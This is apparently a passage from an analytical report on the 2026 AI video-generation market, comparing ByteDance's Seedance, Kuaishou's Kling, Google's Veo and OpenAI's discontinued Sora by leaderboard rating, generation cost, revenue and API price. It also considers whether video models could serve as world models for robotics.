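### Did the rankings depend on loose rules?

Seedance kept its high rank after ByteDance added safeguards. In March, ByteDance tightened its filters in China and released Seedance internationally with restrictions. Seedance joined Arena's text-to-video board only after 6 March, so most of its votes there came after ByteDance had begun tightening its rules. Its rating was higher in November than in May. But Arena may have used a version with fewer restrictions than the one in CapCut, so Arena's visitors may not have encountered the new filters.

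Seedance 2.5 is a better test, because the MPA itself praised its protections. In November, Arena's voters rated it nearly the same as Seedance 2.0. If Seedance had won many of its votes by drawing film characters that rivals couldn't show, blocking those characters should have lowered its rating. Other improvements could have hidden a drop, but there is no sign of a large one.

The tests without public votes are even stronger evidence against an advantage from lenient filters. Seedance also did better than its American rivals in RigidBench, and refusing fewer requests can't explain that result because the simulated scenes contain no celebrities or film characters.

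Training on protected films is much harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that has learned lighting and camera movement from Hollywood films keeps what it learned after its maker stops it from generating Spider-Man, so good results after March aren't evidence against this explanation. Films might also help a model learn how objects move.

But the difference between Chinese and American copyright rules doesn't easily explain the timing of ByteDance's lead. Those rules changed little between December 2025 and June 2026, while first place on Arena's text-to-video board went from Google to ByteDance and back to Google. ByteDance had also made the weaker Seedance 1.5 under the same Chinese rules. Copyright could explain the changes in first place only if ByteDance began using many more protected films for Seedance 2.0, which the studios allege in general terms but haven't shown.

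## Did US companies fall behind or turn away?

Some American companies turned away from video and others fell behind. OpenAI gave up its video generator in March 2026, when Arena's voters still ranked it near the top, and Anthropic never released one. Google and xAI carried on, but ByteDance's best model was ahead of theirs when the Financial Times published its article. OpenAI's departure left fewer American competitors, but it can't explain why the rest were behind.

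### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, an app for sharing AI-made clips, which had gone viral the previous autumn (AP, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). The app and website were to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and began winding down its billion-dollar deal with Disney.

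OpenAI said it dropped Sora because it wanted the computing power for other products. It described a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), and moved the Sora team to research on simulating the physical world for robotics. The Wall Street Journal found other reasons, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises. The app cost about $1 million a day, and its users fell from about a million to around 500,000. OpenAI also had copyright problems, and people inside the company worried that low-quality clips would damage its brand. Besides giving up the app, OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models.

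According to CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round*, Sora earned only about $2 million in total, enough to run it for two days. But OpenAI could afford the loss. The research firm Sacra estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue in February at $25 billion, or about $68 million a day. Chips were probably scarcer than money. Asplund writes in *Why Sora failed* that OpenAI moved Sora's chips to coding and business products to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code.

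Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance* argues that such products earn more per chip than video. It gives no figures for this, but the size of the market supports the argument. In March, Kling, one of the most successful video generators, was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $500 million. Taking all that business would have increased OpenAI's revenue by 2%.

Industry sources also told The Verge that Sora lagged behind its competitors. Sora was only four points behind Google's best text-to-video model on Arena in May, but Artificial Analysis ranked Sora 2 Pro 13th of 23 models with sound. Seedance 2.0 ranked above it on both leaderboards. To catch up, OpenAI would probably have had to pay to develop a new model, which made video an even less attractive use of its chips.

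### What a clip costs to generate

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token takes one pass through the network. A 500-word answer has roughly 700 tokens. A video generator has to process every part of the clip on every pass. By Alibaba's figures for Wan, a five-second clip at 720p has 75,600 tokens, and Kling O1 needs 10 passes to make a clip even after distillation. Combining the two gives a rough comparison:

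75,600 tokens × 10 passes = 756,000 token computations

That is about 1,080 times as many as for the written answer. With Kling O1's original 150 passes, it would be about 16,000 times as many. The difference in cost is smaller, because the best language models are usually larger than video generators and often write long hidden reasoning before they answer. They also use chips less efficiently because they write one token at a time.

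ByteDance's own timing gives a low estimate of the cost in dollars. Seedance 1.0 took 41.4 seconds to generate a five-second clip at 1080p on one Nvidia L20 chip. If the chip costs $1 an hour to rent, an assumed price, the clip costs:

41.4 ÷ 3,600 × $1 = $0.0115

Ten seconds of video would cost between two and five cents to generate, depending on how much of the work grows with the square of the clip's length. This estimate covers only the chip's time, not training, idle chips, storage or staff. It also excludes sound, because Seedance 1.0 made silent clips.

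Outlook Respawn gives a far higher estimate for Sora, $1.30 a clip, but doesn't give a clip length or make clear where the figure comes from. If a clip is ten seconds long, OpenAI was losing money even on developers, who paid $1.00 for ten seconds of Sora 2 video.

A cost of $1.30 per clip is consistent with the reported $1 million a day, which would pay for about 770,000 clips, or about 1.5 for each of Sora's 500,000 remaining users. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) mentions a cost of $15 million a day. That would pay for about 11.5 million clips, or 23 per user, which seems too many for a typical day near the end, though the app may have cost more at its peak.

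### The American companies that stayed

Google kept spending on video. Sacra notes that the company had put Veo into the Gemini app, Flow, YouTube Shorts, Google Vids and its cloud service. Google's main problem in May was probably that its model was older than the Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis gives Veo 3.1's release date as January 2026, before either Seedance 2.0 or HappyHorse. Google announced its next model two days after the Financial Times article, so the newspaper compared new Chinese models with one that Google was about to replace.

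xAI also stayed. It sold Grok Imagine cheaply and followed it with version 1.5. Meta moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, and had entered Arena's top ten with Muse Video by November.

The start-up Runway widened its business by selling a simulator to robotics and self-driving companies, according to The Next Web. Sacra estimates that Runway's annualised revenue had reached $90 million by June 2025, and says its tools cut the cost of a film shot from about $350 to about $10. Sacra still counted Runway among the strongest video start-ups after Sora's closure was known, so CIW's claim that Runway pivoted away from commercial video seems too strong.

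The Next Web argues that China "filled a gap the US left open", noting that OpenAI had left video generation and Anthropic had never entered it. The argument is convincing about the number of good models, since another American developer might have taken some of the top ten places. It is less convincing about first place, because OpenAI had no model close to Seedance when it left and Anthropic had no record in video, so neither would necessarily have led if it had tried harder.

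### Who pays for AI video?

Short dramas are one of the largest uses of AI video in China. They are serials made for phones, with episodes that often last only a minute or two, and AI lets producers make them without a full cast and crew. The average number of short dramas active each day on Kuaishou's app rose more than 350% between January and the autumn, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026), an article on the company's third-quarter results. Advertising spending by the entertainment-content industry, which includes short dramas, more than doubled in a year.

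ByteDance may have gained more from this boom than Kuaishou. DoNews's *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026), a column on Kuaishou's results, puts Seedance's penetration of the short-drama industry at nearly 95%. The column gives no source for the figure and doesn't define "penetration", so it might include producers who use Seedance only occasionally.

Advertisers and shopkeepers use the same tools to make many versions of a clip. In the second quarter, advertisers on Kuaishou spent over 70% more on AI-made short-video ads than a year earlier, according to 快手 (2026), the company's Chinese results release. More than 850,000 merchants used its free AI business tools in the first half of the year, but the tools are also used to write product listings and answer customers, so only some of the merchants were making videos. TMTPost describes a jewellery seller in Yiwu, a Chinese wholesale centre, who posted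 AI clips on foreign sites. One clip had more than a million views, and the seller's conversion rate for enquiries rose by 45%.

A company like Kuaishou can earn money twice from an AI ad, first for generating the clip and then for showing it. Google and Meta can do this too, but American developers without an advertising business can't. The benefit to Kuaishou has been modest so far. In the third quarter, daily spending on AI-made ads was 20% higher than a year earlier, but the company's total advertising revenue fell 11.1%, mainly because online shops spent less.

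Chinese demand is also a weak explanation for Kling's success, because much of its revenue came from abroad. *快手傳分拆可灵AI上市 新一轮融资目标估值1560亿* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, cites industry insiders who said Kling's revenue came mainly from North America and other foreign markets. In early 2026 Kling was also the highest-earning graphics and design app on iPhones in South Korea and Russia, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】快手可靈AI月活躍用戶突破1200萬，料去年收入達1.4億美元* (2026). American companies could have sold to all these customers, and could have reached the ones in North America more easily than Kuaishou could.

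### Kling's revenue and losses

Kling's sales grew quickly until the spring and then levelled off. The late 2025 figure comes from Yicai Global's *Kuaishou’s Stock Rises on Reports of Potential Kling AI Spinoff* (2026), and the next two come from the results Kuaishou published in May (Kuaishou, 2026) and August.

| Quarter | Kling's revenue, in millions of yuan | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
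| October–December 2025 | 340 | – |
| January–March 2026 | More than 650 | More than 300% |
| April–June 2026 | More than 850 | More than 200% |
| July–September 2026 | About 850 (brokers' forecast) | – |

Most of the growth in Kling's second-quarter revenue had already happened by March. Kuaishou's July filing put Kling's annualised revenue in March at about $500 million. Second-quarter revenue of 850 million yuan also comes to about $500 million a year at the filing's exchange rate. Monthly revenue therefore hardly changed between March and June, or over the summer if the brokers were right. Competition is a likely cause, since Seedance 2.0 had become widely available outside China in April. Kuaishou's chief executive said Kling's sales rose again after the full release of Kling 4.0 in October, according to 每日经济新闻.

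The 100 million users reported for Kling in June were probably registrations, since it had just over 12 million monthly users in January. Sacra estimates that Kling earns about $4 a year per registered creator, so most presumably pay nothing.

Kling also loses money. According to Kuaishou's July filing, Kling had a net loss of 1.9 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of about 1.1 billion, after a loss of 0.5 billion in 2024. That implies costs of about 3 billion yuan, or $1.2 million a day, slightly more than Sora's reported daily cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kling's includes staff and probably training. But they suggest that Kling survived because it had paying customers and an owner willing to accept losses, rather than because it was cheap to run.

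Kuaishou had fewer attractive alternatives than OpenAI. Kling made up only 2.4% of Kuaishou's revenue in the second quarter, but the live-streaming business was shrinking and advertising was growing by just 4.4%. Kuaishou planned to more than double its capital spending to 26 billion yuan in 2026, largely for the computing power behind Kling and its other AI models. ByteDance's planned annual capital spending was almost eight times as large, according to DoNews. On 19 November, Kuaishou (2026) reported a third-quarter loss of 959 million yuan, compared with a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. Its capital spending contributed to the loss.

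Outside investors are now sharing the cost. Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026), dated 12 May, addressed press reports about outside funding and a separate listing. Under the July agreement, a new subsidiary called Beijing Kling takes over the video business and raises up to $3 billion at a valuation of $15 billion before the new money, which is 30 times March's annualised revenue. Kuaishou also promised that for at least five years it would not control any other company that mainly makes video generators.

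Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026) reports that investors had taken up the whole $3 billion by 31 August. A state-backed AI fund contributed 1.4 billion yuan, about 7% of the total, and Alibaba and Baidu also invested. The investors can require Beijing Kling to buy back their shares in certain circumstances, which gives them some protection if the business does poorly. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Kling chose three banks in October for a Hong Kong listing that could raise at least $1 billion and take place as early as 2027.

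### Are Chinese tools cheaper?

American video generators often cost developers less than Chinese ones in mid-2026. The table gives API prices, which developers pay the model's maker, and ratings from the same Artificial Analysis leaderboard for text-to-video with sound.

| Model | Country | Rating | Price per minute | Price of ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | China | 1211 | None listed | – |
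| HappyHorse 1.0 | China | 1211 | None listed | – |
| Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | China | 1099 | $16.80 | $2.80 |
| Veo 3.1 | US | 1094 | $24.00 | $4.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | US | 1089 | $9.00 | $1.50 |
| Sora 2 | US | 1080 | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | China | 1079 | $9.60 | $1.60 |
| Grok Imagine | US | 1078 | $4.20 | $0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | US | 1075 | $4.80 | $0.80 |
| Sora 2 Pro | US | 1072 | $30.00 | $5.00 |
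| Wan 2.6 | China | 1029 | $9.00 | $1.50 |

China's Kling cost 30% less than the standard version of Veo 3.1 but four times as much as Grok Imagine. Its 21-point lead over Grok Imagine means that voters should prefer Kling's clip only 53% of the time. The two best Chinese models had no listed price, so the table can't show whether they were good value.

By December Google had a better and cheaper model than ByteDance's newest. On 1 December Arena ranked Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash above ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 in image-to-video, and listed Google's model at $0.70 a video and ByteDance's at $2.31. Clip length could explain part of the price difference.

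ByteDance had raised its prices in China from 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 at 720p to 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5, a 52% increase, according to TMTPost. Other Chinese companies were cutting theirs. In October, Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 Preview at an introductory price of 0.09 yuan a second, or about 80 cents a minute, for the cheapest option. Kling cost about 1.2 yuan a second at 1080p, or roughly $10.60 a minute, well below its price in the mid-2026 table. A short-drama maker in China may therefore pay less than a foreign developer. Even so, some producers told TMTPost that the strongest models were beyond their budgets, and that they used them only for their best scripts.

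A low price doesn't help much if most clips are unusable. Some Chinese studios employed people to generate the same shot repeatedly until one version worked. TMTPost cites a brokerage report that put Seedance 2.0's success rate at up to about 90%, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. A $2.31 clip costs $2.57 per usable result at a 90% success rate, while a 70-cent clip costs $3.50 at 20%.

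The success rates are rough, and the 20% isn't an estimate for Google's current model. If Seedance 2.5 also succeeds 90% of the time, Google's model needs to succeed only 27% of the time to cost the same per usable clip. But in the spring, when many rival tools failed more often, Seedance could have cost less per usable clip despite its higher price per clip. That may be partly why customers called Chinese tools good value.

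Individual creators usually pay for a subscription instead of using an API. Kling's subscriptions cost between $6.99 and $127.99 a month, which limits what a hobbyist can spend by accident. The Financial Times's claim about lower prices covers only individual creators, so the API prices don't disprove it. A proper comparison would count how many clips of the same length and resolution each subscription includes, and how long users wait for them.

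Large customers outside China could face a different problem, a high minimum spend. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance asked some US clients for at least $2 million, which would buy about 866,000 clips at December's price for Seedance 2.5. Even the retailer in the article that wanted 100,000 product videos would need only $231,000 worth, if every clip worked the first time. That minimum can make the tool expensive for a medium-sized business whatever the price per clip.

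### Could leaving video be a mistake?

Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion argues, according to The Next Web, that video generators could matter far beyond entertainment. To make a convincing clip, a model has to learn something about how objects move and what causes what. Developers hope to use that to build a "world model", a system that predicts how the physical world will change. A robot could then try out an action in the model before doing it, and a self-driving car could use the model to practise for crashes.

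If this works, a company that stops making video generators could fall behind in robotics as well. China would be well placed, since it already makes most of the world's humanoid robots. Runway's chief executive, Cris Valenzuela, told Thorbecke that moving from video to simulation was a natural progression. Runway already has paying customers for its simulator, and Black Forest Labs is also working towards world models.

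But a video can look right without being physically accurate. A viewer may accept any plausible path for a falling cup, while a robot has to predict where a particular cup will go if it pushes with a particular force. In its research on Sora, OpenAI found that larger video models learned to keep scenes consistent in three dimensions and to keep track of objects that were out of sight, but still got simple events such as breaking glass wrong. Newer models have the same weakness, as their poor scores on RigidBench and WorldReasonBench show.

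OpenAI kept the Sora team to work on simulation, which suggests that it takes the idea seriously but doesn't think it needs a video product to pursue it. It may be right, because building a simulator for robots depends more on records of actions and their results than on people's opinions about clips. But OpenAI gave up the requests and revenue that a popular generator brings in, and it cancelled training of new video models that the simulation team might have used.

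Better evidence would be a result showing that robots trained partly on generated video do a task more reliably than robots trained in an ordinary physics simulator. Thorbecke's argument, as The Next Web presents it, includes no such result, though Runway's sales show that some companies think the approach is worth paying for.
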